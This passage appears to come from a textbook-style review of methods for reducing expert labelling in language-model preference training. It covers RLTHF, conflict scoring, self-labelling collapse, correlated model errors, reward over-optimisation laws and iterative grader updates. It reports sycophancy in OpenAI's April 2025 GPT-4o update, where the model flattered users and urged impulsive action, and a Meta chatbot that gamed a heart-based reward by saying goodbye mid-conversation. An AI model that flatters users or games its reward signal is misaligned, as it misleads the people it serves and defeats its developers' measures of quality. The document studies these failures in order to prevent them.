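The method also needs human labels for the whole initial set. At $50 a judgement, labelling an initial set of 10,000 comparisons costs $500,000, and training all the reward models costs extra. Suppose the router then sends 30% of any further comparisons to people. A developer with 100,000 comparisons in total buys 37,000 human labels for $1.85 million, instead of $5 million for all of them. With 15,000 comparisons, the developer needs 11,500 human labels and saves less than a quarter.

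### Finding the model's likely mistakes

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, avoid the initial double labelling. GPT-4o labels every comparison, and a reward model trains on those labels. The software then ranks the same comparisons by

margin = score of the answer GPT-4o preferred − score of the other answer

A large positive margin means that the label fits the pattern of the other labels. If the margin is small or negative, the reward model predicts the label only weakly or predicts the opposite, even though it was trained on that label, so the label may be a mistake.

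The software automatically reverses the labels with the most negative margins, and people label the comparisons that come next in the ranking. A new reward model then trains on the GPT-4o labels with large margins and on people's labels, each repeated four times for extra weight. This process runs in rounds on a random quarter of the dataset, and people label 4% of that quarter in each round. The last reward model labels the full dataset.

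Xu and colleagues tested this on 161,000 comparisons of chatbot answers and on the 93,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries that Gleave and Irving used. On the chatbot answers, human labels for 6% of the dataset, or about 9,700 comparisons, raised accuracy on separate test data from 74.7% to 89.6%. On the summaries, human labels for 7%, or about 6,500 comparisons, raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%.

The 15-point gain on the chatbot answers is much larger than the 6% of labels that people supplied, so the reward model must have applied their corrections to similar comparisons. It couldn't do this without human labels. In a test that started from the weaker GPT-4o mini, five rounds with human labels raised accuracy to 88%. Accuracy stayed at about 76% when the five rounds used no human labels, and also when human labels were used without the repetition and filtering.

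The researchers then trained language models on the different sets of labels. Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared each model's answers with those of the model before preference training. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each model won:

| Source of the labels | Chatbot answers | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2 | 59.2 |
| GPT-4o, with 6–7% from people at random | 52.5 | 59.8 |
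| RLTHF, with 6–7% from people | 58.1 | 62.3 |
| "Human" labels for everything | 55.7 | 60.2 |
| Original human labels for everything | 51.0 | 59.4 |

These results support the claim that RLTHF matches full human labelling with 6–7% of the labels. Xu and colleagues also claim that it beats full labelling, but its lead of about two points is within the margin of error for 4,000 test cases.

The last two rows differ because no people took part in the experiment. The "human" labels came from the existing datasets. The researchers trained a reward model on all the original labels, then reversed every label that conflicted with its predictions, which was 25% of the chatbot labels and 20% of the summary labels. RLTHF therefore had to recover one reward model's preferences by training another, which is probably easier than learning from people.

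Xu and colleagues justify the change by pointing to mistakes in the original labels, and the table suggests that the change did improve the labels. But they also explain that the mistakes cluster among the comparisons that RLTHF sends to people. A developer using the method would therefore be buying human labels where people are least reliable. Annotators with fewer comparisons to judge may take more care, as the researchers hope, but the experiment doesn't test that.

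### When the policy and the reward model disagree

RLTHF looks for labels that a reward model can't fit. Liu, Khajavi and colleagues (2025), in *Targeting Misalignment*, look for answers on which the reward model and the policy disagree. The policy writes several answers to a prompt, and each answer y gets a conflict score:

conflict = | (r(y) − average r) / SD of r − (log π(y) − average log π) / SD of log π |

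Here r is the reward model's score, π(y) is the probability the policy assigns to the answer, and the averages and standard deviations (SD) cover all the answers to that prompt. If the reward is 2 standard deviations above its average and the log-probability is half a standard deviation below its average, the conflict is 2.5.

A second measure compares the two rankings of the answers:

agreement = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

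Agreement between the two rankings runs from −1 if they are opposite to 1 if they are identical. Eight answers make 28 pairs, so if the rankings agree on 10 pairs and disagree on 18, agreement is −0.29. A prompt goes to a person if agreement is low and average conflict is high. The reward model trains on the person's feedback, and then the policy trains against the improved reward model.

In one example, a user asks how to hide the disposal of toxic chemicals. The reward model was trained without examples of environmental harm and gives a high score to an answer with instructions. The policy assigns that answer a low probability, so the answer goes to review because the two models conflict. The conflict score can also raise false alarms. Long answers have low total probabilities, so a long answer that deserves its high reward may look like a conflict.

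Liu and colleagues tested the method on safety and helpfulness, using a policy and a reward model trained on mostly different data. On safety, where a lower score is better, ordinary training reached 3.92. Extra feedback on randomly chosen answers lowered the score to −0.64, and the same amount on high-conflict answers lowered it to −2.90. On helpfulness, where a higher score is better, the score was −2.32 with ordinary training, 1.03 with extra feedback on random answers and 3.36 with extra feedback on high-conflict answers.

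Again, no people took part. A larger reward model both gave the feedback and measured the results, though the advantage was similar when GPT-4o gave the feedback. Raising the conflict threshold reduced the number of answers that got feedback, yet the results improved even when the researchers chose the same smaller number of answers at random, which is hard to explain. Better selection therefore can't account for all of the improvement at high thresholds.

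### When a model's agreement with itself is misleading

A language model can also label its own training data. For a maths problem, it writes eight solutions, the most common answer is taken as correct, and the model is trained to favour the solutions that reached that answer. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that this improved models at first and then caused a collapse. Training on a wrong majority answer makes the model more likely to give that answer, so its labels get steadily worse. When the researchers left out the problems with wrong majority answers, training stayed stable.

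They measure the value of buying the correct answer by how much it would change the training signal. Each solution gets a reward of 1 if its answer matches the label and 0 otherwise. Its *advantage* is the reward minus the average reward for the eight solutions, divided by their standard deviation. The corrective advantage gap is

gap = √(sum over the solutions of (advantage with the correct answer − advantage with the majority answer)²)

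Suppose five solutions give 12, two give 15 and one gives 9:

| Correct answer | Gap |
|---|---|
| 12, the majority answer | 0 |
| 15 | 5.3 |
| 9 | 4.9 |
| None of these | 2.8 |

A label is worth most when the majority is wrong but some solutions are right, because training can then reinforce those solutions.

The learner can't calculate the gap before it has the label, so Wang and colleagues predict it in two steps. First, a small classifier estimates whether the majority answer is correct, using the solutions' lengths, the spread of their answers and the language model's internal state. The model trains on the majority answers that look most reliable, usually for a quarter of the problems. For the other problems, a second classifier predicts how many of the solutions outside the majority are correct, which determines the expected gap. The learner requests labels for the problems with the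 largest expected gaps, up to 20% of the total, and drops the rest. These labels also train both classifiers.

The table gives average scores on six maths tests for three sizes of the Qwen3 model:

| Labels | 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority answers only | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| 20% bought at random | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| 20% bought where answers vary most | 22.5 | 31.5 | 36.9 |
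| 20% bought by predicted gap | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
| Correct answers for everything | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

The new method achieved 55% to 88% of the gain from having every correct answer. Collecting labels where the model's answers varied most was no better than collecting them at random.

Dropping doubtful problems seems to have mattered as much as choosing which labels to buy. Wang and colleagues tested a learner that was given the true gaps, and it did worse than their method because it still trained on the remaining wrong majority answers. The random and uncertainty rules also improved when the model trained only on the bought labels.

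The dataset already contained the correct answers, so the experiment again involved no new human judgements. Competition maths problems also have a single right answer, but there is often no such answer when experts judge a treatment plan.

### Errors that every model makes confidently

All three methods request a human label only when there is some sign of a possible error. Suppose a medical guideline has just changed the recommended dose of a drug. GPT-4o prefers answers with the old dose, the reward model learns that preference, and the policy gives the old dose with high probability. The label's margin is large, the policy and the reward model agree, and all eight answers are the same, so no person sees the comparison. The two-step classifier might learn to recognise such cases, but it gets no human labels for the problems it rates most reliable, so its mistakes on those problems will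 probably go undetected.

Using models from different companies gives limited protection against shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong options at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

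*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even stronger overlap. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. But at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, so asking a person whenever the models disagreed would have caught nearly every error, though people would also have had to answer every question that only the weakest model got wrong.

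Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, divided labels between a model and people. The task was to judge whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. The model judged each sentence up to 50 times, and its confidence was the share of verdicts that matched the most common one. People judged the 280 sentences for which its confidence was 62% or less. The model alone was right 87.7% of the time, the human raters' majority verdict 80.6%, and the combination 89.3%. Letting the raters see the evidence the model had found, but not its verdict, raised the combined figure to 91.3%.

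These figures also show that the model was confident in more than half of its errors. It made about 236 errors, of which only about 111 were in the 280 sentences that people judged. People did not judge the other 125, so even perfect raters would have brought the combination to only 93.5%.

The router in *Hybrid Preferences* is less exposed to this problem because people labelled everything in its initial set, including the comparisons on which GPT-4 was confidently wrong. If those errors cluster in one subject, the router can learn to send comparisons on that subject to people. This protection is one benefit of the expensive double labelling, though it won't cover a guideline that changes later.

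### Checking labels that nobody questioned

A cheaper remedy is to send people a random sample of the comparisons on which the models agree. *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026) did this with information that a model had extracted from clinical trial protocols. Reviewers checked the 40 items with the lowest confidence and 24 chosen at random from the rest. They confirmed 35 of the 40 and all 24 of the others. But 24 items are too few to show much, because even if 10% of the rest were wrong, the sample would contain no errors about 8% of the time.

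*AudioProcessBench* (2026) used a larger sample, 200 cases on which two model annotators had agreed completely. Two people reviewed these cases and agreed with each other more than 95% of the time about where the reasoning went wrong. *AudioProcessBench* took this as a sign that the models' agreement was reliable, but agreement between the reviewers doesn't show how often the models were right.

A random sample of human labels can also correct an estimate of average quality, even when every model fails on the same cases. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tested this by reversing all the simulated judges' responses on about 8% of cases, and the estimates stayed valid. The target in the experiments was for people to label 5% to 15% of cases, or 500 to 1,500 labels, which would cost $25,000 to $75,000 at $50 each.

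Repairing a training set is harder. Suppose models label 94,000 comparisons without flagging any as doubtful, and 2,820 of the labels (3%) are wrong. Having people check a random 1,000 costs $50,000 and finds about 30 errors. The developer can then estimate the error rate at roughly 2% to 4%, but correcting those 30 labels removes only about 1% of the errors. The check is much more useful if the errors have something in common. If 20 of the 30 involve the same drug, the developer can have people check every comparison that mentions it.

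The reviewers also have to be more accurate than the models on these cases. On the sentences where Jain and colleagues' model was confident, its labels were right about 92% of the time, and the human raters' majority labels about 82%. Replacing the model's labels with the raters' would have added errors, so a check like this needs experts, or at least people with much more time for each case.

Developers can also give the corrected comparisons back to the model as examples. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a model given human guidance and retrieved examples matched human-verified labels more often than people working without models did, by 12 percentage points on one measure and 8 on another. When a model predicts some people's preferences badly, developers can also correct for this directly in training. Ding and colleagues used their human labels to correct the bias in the remaining model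 labels. This hardly changed the average result but helped the people whom the model had served worst.

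## Training a chatbot on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down

Chatbot users label answers for free whenever they click thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, after training it partly on these clicks. The new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily, a fault researchers call *sycophancy*, and OpenAI withdrew it within days.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the release began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began to restore an earlier version of the model, which took about a day. Besides flattering people, the model had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them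 to act on impulse. When one user asked as a joke whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT answered that it had potential. That example comes from *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

### What a thumbs-up measures

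User ratings are plentiful as well as free. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI's accounts don't give the share of answers that users rate, but *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 0.1% of answers on Meta's chatbot receive a heart. If each ChatGPT user got just one answer a week and rated answers at that rate, OpenAI would collect 500,000 ratings a week. The same number of expert judgements would cost $25 million at $50 each. The ratings also come from real conversations about whatever people bring to the chatbot.

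But users are bad at judging accuracy. Someone who asks what a blood test means usually can't tell whether the answer is correct, so she rates how clear and reassuring it is. The reward model that Han and colleagues trained on heart reactions was poor at telling factual answers from false ones. It also sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, because users rarely respond to a refusal with a heart.

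A rating is even weaker evidence of whether an answer served the user's long-term interest, because people usually rate an answer before they know how the advice worked out. A man who is told that his business plan is brilliant may click thumbs-up, then lose his savings on the business six months later.

### How OpenAI explained the update

In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its second, from 2 May, is more specific. OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mixture of reward signals, which cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial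 when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Someone asks about a bad business plan. On a scale from 0 to 1, the main reward signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the predicted user rating is 0.3 for the honest answer and 0.9 for the flattering one. If user ratings make up 15% of the total reward, the honest answer leads by 0.08. If a second change adds another signal with the same scores as the user ratings, also weighted at 15%, the flattering answer leads by 0.04. A developer who tests each change separately would see the honest answer win both times and miss that the two changes together reward flattery.

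This explanation is plausible but not established. OpenAI called it an early assessment and said only that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. Neither account describes an experiment in which OpenAI retrained the model without the thumbs signal to measure the difference. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that teams at OpenAI reached a similar conclusion, that training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. They also report that the late-March version OpenAI went back to was sycophantic too. A signal introduced in April can't have caused that earlier sycophancy, although the first account suggests that OpenAI was already using thumbs ratings in some form.

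Outside researchers haven't settled what generally makes models more sycophantic either. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes that it is often unclear whether the cause is the reward model, the training algorithm or the interaction between them.

### What OpenAI knew before the release

OpenAI had three kinds of evidence about how the new version behaved. Its offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, but none of the ones it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. The users who got the new version seemed to like it. Four employees told the New York Times that people preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily.

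The only doubts came from expert testers, some of whom said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. According to OpenAI, they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, however, report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too eager to validate users, and that three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became a formal objection.

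OpenAI gave the users' response more weight than the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision. It would have been reasonable if the A/B test had been independent of the training, but both used thumbs-up clicks. A model that has learned to earn thumbs-up should do well on such a test whether or not its answers have improved.

It is less clear why the public disliked a model that the test users had liked. People may enjoy flattery at first but find it irritating after several answers, or those who complained online may have differed from typical users.

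After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour or personality as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B test looks good. It also said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process, would give more weight to hands-on testing, and would sometimes let volunteers try a model before its release. In August, OpenAI said in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it was improving its measures of long-term usefulness and had changed how it uses feedback, but it did not explain what had changed.

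OpenAI still tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. This proxy signal has a similar weakness, because people may return to a chatbot that flatters them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and MIT, in which those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Their troubles may have led to the heavy use rather than resulted from it, but either way, heavy use was not a sign that they were doing well.

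### How far a developer can push a proxy

If OpenAI's explanation is right, the update was a case of over-optimisation. The standard measurements of this effect come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human labellers and treated its scores as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models on up to 90,000 of its comparisons, then optimised answers against the smaller models' scores.

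The simplest way to do this is best-of-n selection, in which the policy writes n answers and the software keeps the one with the highest score. As n grows, the selected answers become less and less typical of the policy. The *KL divergence* measures how far they have moved. For each selected answer, one takes the logarithm of how many times more likely selection has made it, then averages over all of them. For best-of-n selection, with natural logarithms, the usual formula is

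KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Gao and colleagues define d as the square root of this number and found that

true reward = d(α − βd)

α sets how fast the true reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly the reward model's errors pull it back down. The formula was chosen using values of n up to 1,000, and it held up in a new experiment with n up to 60,000.

The slope of this curve is α − 2βd, so the true reward peaks at d = α/(2β). Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25. The peak is then at d = 2, where the KL divergence is 4 and n is about 147:

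| Answers to choose from (n) | KL | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Choosing from 60,000 answers is hardly better than choosing from four, even though the chosen answer scores much higher on the smaller reward model. A developer who sees only that score cannot tell that answer quality has peaked and started to fall.

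For reinforcement learning, the formula is d(α − β log d), with different constants. Reinforcement learning uses much more KL divergence for the same gain, so a safe distance for one method may be wrong for the other. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula also fits DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgements in place of the true reward.

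Random errors alone don't usually produce the fall. Suppose the reward model's score is the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance. An answer that scores 2 points above average then has an expected true reward 1 point above average. Half the apparent gain is noise, but a higher score still means a better answer on average. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, longer answers may be better among those that people have compared, so the reward model gives longer answers higher scores. Selecting for high scores can then produce answers so long that the extra length no longer improves them. Careless clicks on a thumbs-up button are therefore less dangerous than a consistent preference for flattery.

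The curve can have other shapes. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites work from 2025 that found four shapes under different conditions: steady improvement, a rise and then a fall, an immediate decline, and a decline followed by improvement. A proxy that is wrong by the same amount on every answer, for instance, does no harm, because only differences between scores matter.

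### Why more ratings would not have fixed the problem

In the 2022 experiment, more comparisons led to higher true rewards and less over-optimisation. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much more data can help. With M comparisons and a limit of K on the KL divergence, the achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

√min(log M, K)

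The smaller of the two quantities limits the gain, so once K exceeds about log M, moving the policy further stops helping and risks over-optimisation. Experiments tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, smaller reward models, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. By the formula, that 500-fold increase in comparisons raises the achievable gain by only about 40%. A curve in log M fitted some of the data about as well as one in √log M, so the exact form is uncertain, but both grow slowly. Curves proportional to M or √M fitted far worse.

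In both experiments, the labels are correct by definition because they come from the gold model, whose score counts as the truth. A developer who trains on thumbs ratings faces two possible sources of error. The reward model may predict the ratings badly, and the ratings may differ from what a careful judge would say. Gao and colleagues name the second as the main limitation of their work. Collecting more ratings reduces only the first, just as collecting more verdicts from a biased grader doesn't remove its bias.

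### Hearts at Meta

The second gap is visible in an experiment that Han and colleagues ran at Meta. They chose the heart reaction as their signal partly because it correlated with users staying. A 10-percentage-point higher share of hearts on someone's first day was associated with 8% higher odds that the person was still active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. They trained a reward model to predict the chance that an answer would receive a heart, using a million answers, a tenth of which had received one.

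The predicted score worked well for testing new models. Across ten versions of the chatbot, none optimised directly for hearts, the average predicted score on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts in live tests. Meta could therefore estimate before a release whether users would send more hearts or fewer.

The researchers then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that differed only in the weight on the heart score. The weights on helpfulness and safety, which reward models trained on expert annotators' labels measured, stayed at 0.7 and 0.3. Each version answered at least a million live prompts:

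| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts from live users | baseline | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers on a test set | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.7% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

At a weight of 0.1, users sent more hearts and the model lost little helpfulness, which Han and colleagues consider a healthy balance. The gain in hearts is uncertain, though, with a 95% interval of about 1% to 19%. At a weight of 0.3, the helpfulness score fell by 0.25 points. If the Bradley–Terry formula holds for these averages, annotators would prefer the baseline's answer about 56% of the time.

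The model said "bye" more often because farewells in the training data were twice as likely as other messages to receive a heart, which people often send as they leave a conversation. It sometimes said goodbye in the middle of a conversation. When one user typed gibberish, it wished them a fantastic day and said goodbye, and did so again after each further message. It also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

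Live users did send more hearts, so the reward model was still predicting hearts reasonably well, but hearts were no longer a good sign of a helpful answer. Han and colleagues suggest, but did not test, rewarding the heart score only when the helpfulness score is high, which should allow the chatbot to say goodbye when the user expects it.

### A button press as evidence

Christiano had already argued for a different use of such buttons in a May 2016 post on *semi-supervised reinforcement learning*. An ordinary reinforcement learning system receives a reward for every attempt at its task, but a semi-supervised one sees the reward for only some attempts, which the developer picks at random or the system requests. It also has to learn from the attempts whose reward it doesn't see. The reward can then be an evaluation too expensive to carry out every time.

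One of Christiano's examples is a user who presses a reward button when the system does well. If the press is the reward, anything that produces presses counts as success, including flattery. Christiano proposed treating the press as evidence about the result of the expensive evaluation instead. The system then gets only as much credit for a flattering answer as careful judges think it deserves, even if the user presses the button.

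To combine users' ratings with expert judgements, ChatGPT's developer would need experts to judge a regular sample of answers, checking the facts and considering the possible consequences of the advice. A model would learn from this sample what a rating indicates about an answer's quality in each kind of conversation. For example, a thumbs-up might be good evidence of quality when the answer is a recipe, but almost no evidence when the answer praises a user's business plan. The sample has to include unrated answers, since most answers get no rating and the users who give ratings may be unusual. With 20 kinds of conversation and 200 judgements for each, the developer could estimate the share of good answers in each kind to within about 7 percentage points. At $50 a judgement, this would cost $200,000.

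The developer would have to repeat this as the policy changes, even if users keep rating as before. Suppose users give a thumbs-up to 8% of flattering answers and 4% of honest ones. If the policy flatters 10% of the time, flattering answers get 18% of the thumbs-ups. If training raises the share of flattering answers to 60%, they get 75% of the thumbs-ups. A model that learned from the first policy how often a thumbs-up goes to an honest answer would badly overrate the second.

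Gao and colleagues use the formula for reinforcement learning to estimate that splitting the same distance d into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds βd log k to the true reward. This assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round, which they did not test. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites a study in which retraining reward models on updated human feedback slowed over-optimisation, though each further round helped less.

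Expert judgements can also be wrong, because an expert who reads one conversation can't see what happened to the user afterwards. But OpenAI's expert testers noticed a problem that the user ratings had missed. OpenAI's rules for model behaviour already discouraged sycophancy, so judges would have had a written standard to apply.

### Finding failures that experts would not look for

User ratings also cover conversations that no expert would have thought to test. OpenAI said after the withdrawal that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much a year earlier. Test prompts from that earlier year would contain few such conversations, but ratings arrive as soon as people start using the chatbot in a new way.

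Thumbs-down clicks are especially useful for choosing which answers experts should read. Suppose 1,000 of a million answers contain a serious mistake, and users give a thumbs-down to 10% of those and 0.5% of the others. That makes about 5,100 clicks, 100 of them on serious mistakes. An expert would find one serious mistake in every 51 answers with a thumbs-down, compared with one in every 1,000 answers chosen at random. The clicks are a poor measure of quality here, since 98% of them are on answers without a serious mistake, but they reduce the reading needed to find each serious mistake by about 95%. Users seldom give flattering answers a thumbs-down, so experts would still need a random sample to find those.

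## Updating a cheap grader with fresh expert feedback during training

A grader that learned from expert judgements becomes less reliable as the policy changes, so a developer has to keep buying new judgements during training. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, measured how many this takes. They study tasks where experts can judge any single output well but can't judge nearly as many outputs as training produces. In one experiment, training directly on the expert's scores used roughly 150,000 judgements. At half an hour and $50 each, these would take 75,000 hours and cost $7.5 million.

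Ye and Benton used a stronger language model in place of human experts throughout, which let them compare the cheap methods with training in which that model judges everything.

### Two tasks and a stand-in expert

In the first task, Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, wrote 1,000-word stories on short suggested topics. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a detailed critique of each story, then scored the story from 0 to 100. When Opus graded the same story several times, its scores typically varied by 4 or 5 points.

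In the second task, Claude Haiku 4.5 read an AI alignment research proposal and planned the best first experiment, which one researcher should be able to finish in about a week. The roughly 360 proposals came from two training programmes for alignment researchers. Claude Opus 4.5 scored the plans on a scale where 50 represented the work of a median alignment researcher.

The cheap grader in each task started as another copy of the model in training, so it was much weaker than the expert. A developer's grader might likewise be much weaker than a human specialist.

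To compare methods, Ye and Benton use the *performance gap recovered*:

gap recovered = (score reached − starting score) / (best score − starting score)

The expert gives all three scores. The best score is the one the policy reached when trained directly on the expert's scores, which was 39 points above the starting score for stories and 18 points above it for plans. For example, if stories started at 40, the best score would be 79, and a method that reached 60 would recover 20/39, or 51%, of the gap.

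The best score depends on a stopping point that Ye and Benton chose by hand, because training for longer on the expert's own scores made the outputs lose their variety. A method that recovers 100% of the gap has matched the policy at that point, as judged by Opus, but people might rank the two policies differently.

### The loop

In the baseline, the cheap grader received the same instructions as the expert but no corrections, and the policy trained on its scores. The expert's scores for the policy rose at first, then fell within a few hundred steps. At its best, the policy had recovered 8% of the gap for stories and 39% for plans, or about 3 and 7 points. The baseline still needed some expert judgements, because Ye and Benton had the expert check the policy every 50 to 100 steps to find the best moment to stop.

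In the simpler of their two methods, they correct the grader by changing its prompt:

1. The expert judges outputs from the current policy and explains each score.
2. A strong language model reads ten of these judgements and writes a rubric for the cheap grader. It does this 20 times for stories and 10 times for plans. The researchers keep the three rubrics whose grades agree best with the expert's on a separate set of 800 to 960 outputs.
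3. The policy trains for 50 steps against the average grade.
4. The expert judges about 100 new outputs. If the average score has held up, the policy trains for another 50 steps. If it has clearly fallen, the process returns to step 1.

The checks in step 4 matter because Ye and Benton found over-optimisation hard to reverse once it had happened.

The other method fine-tunes the grader on the expert's critiques and scores, so that it learns to write similar critiques before it gives a score. Fine-tuned graders withstood training better, so they were updated at fixed intervals of 250 to 800 steps rather than when the expert's scores fell.

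| Method | Stories: gap recovered | Stories: expert judgements | Plans: gap recovered | Plans: expert judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected grader | 8% | checks only | 39% | checks only |
| Rubrics in the grader's prompt | up to 35% | about 3,000 | about 35% | 30 times fewer than direct training |
| Separate examples for each task | about 35% | about 5,000 | no improvement | not given |
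| Fine-tuning, smallest version | about 80% | 3,000, then 1,500 per update | 100% | 3,000, then 1,500 per update |
| Fine-tuning, largest version | 100% | 20,000, then 10,000 per update | 100% | 6,000, then 3,000 per update |

For stories, rubrics needed about 50 times fewer judgements than direct training. Fine-tuning needed up to 20 times fewer to recover about 80% of the gap, and 3 times fewer to recover all of it. For plans, fine-tuning recovered the whole gap with 10 times fewer judgements.

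Most of the rubrics' benefit came in the first round. Once the policy had trained against the grader, further changes to the prompt hardly helped. Using complete gradings as examples mostly worked worse than using rubrics, except when each story topic had its own examples. For plans, the grader with rubrics did no better than the uncorrected grader, so a developer would have paid for thousands of judgements and gained nothing. Ye and Benton suggest that a more capable model may benefit less from explicit guidance on how to grade.

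Fine-tuning looks like the better purchase for stories too. At $50 per judgement and with three updates, the smallest version would cost $375,000 for 7,500 judgements, and the largest would cost $2.5 million for 50,000. Closing the last fifth of the gap would therefore cost more than $2 million extra. However, an intermediate version with three times as many judgements as the smallest also recovered about 80% of the gap, and Ye and Benton attribute the shortfall mainly to training that became unstable in later rounds. Better settings might prevent that instability and close the gap for less money.

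Fine-tuning the story grader on too few examples at first made it agree with the expert less than it had before. It improved only with more examples and repeated passes over them, so even the smallest version starts with 3,000 judgements.

### Old judgements and damaged policies

Ye and Benton also trained new story policies from the beginning, each against a fine-tuned grader from a different round. Training against the second-round and third-round graders led to full recovery, but training against the first-round grader, which was fine-tuned only on outputs from the untrained policy, did not. The later graders were also fine-tuned on more judgements in total, so the test doesn't separate the effect of the number of judgements from that of their freshness. But the graders' agreement with the expert was about equal on outputs from a policy near its starting point and differed on outputs from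 policies that had trained for several hundred steps.

A developer can therefore use the loop mainly to produce a good grader and then discard the policy that helped to produce it. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) found the same approach most reliable in a simulation with much smaller models. A 7-billion-parameter reward model stood in for the human labellers, and the policy and its reward model went through four rounds of new comparisons and retraining. Over-optimisation shrank each round but never disappeared, and most of the improvement came in the first three rounds. Policies that restarted from the original model each round did best, while those that carried on from the previous round often failed to recover from earlier over-optimisation.

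Wolf and colleagues also found that training each new reward model on all the comparisons so far worked clearly better than training it on the latest round alone. Storing old judgements costs almost nothing, so a developer has little reason to discard them.

*Off-policy* methods are designed to get still more from old judgements. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) retrains the reward model on the original labels, but weights each one by how much the policy's chance of producing that answer has changed. If the policy has become five times as likely to write an answer, its label counts five times as much. This improved results on summaries and chatbot answers without any new labels. Like any use of old labels, it can't cover kinds of answers that only the newer policy gives.

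### Why critiques last longer than scores

Ye and Benton trained one story grader on the expert's scores alone, using as many judgements as the largest version of fine-tuning did. The policy over-optimised against this grader within 200 steps of every update, while the graders trained on full critiques lasted 800 steps between updates.

A score doesn't show what the expert objected to. Suppose an expert gives a long story a score of 45 because its ending contradicts its opening. A grader trained only on the score may learn that long stories are bad. That rule may work well on the first policy's stories, but the policy can earn a high grade by writing short stories that contradict themselves. A critique identifies the contradiction, so the grader can learn to check for contradictions in stories of any length.

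However, the grader trained on scores gave a number directly, while the one trained on critiques wrote a critique before giving a score. Some of the difference in their results may come from that extra reasoning rather than from what the critiques taught.

Another test makes the critiques look more important. Ye and Benton showed the grader an expert's critique without the score, had it write its own assessment of the story, and trained it on those assessments after removing any that mentioned the critique. This recovered about 80% of the gap, as much as training on both critiques and scores from the same number of judgements, so experts who dislike scoring stories could apparently give only critiques.

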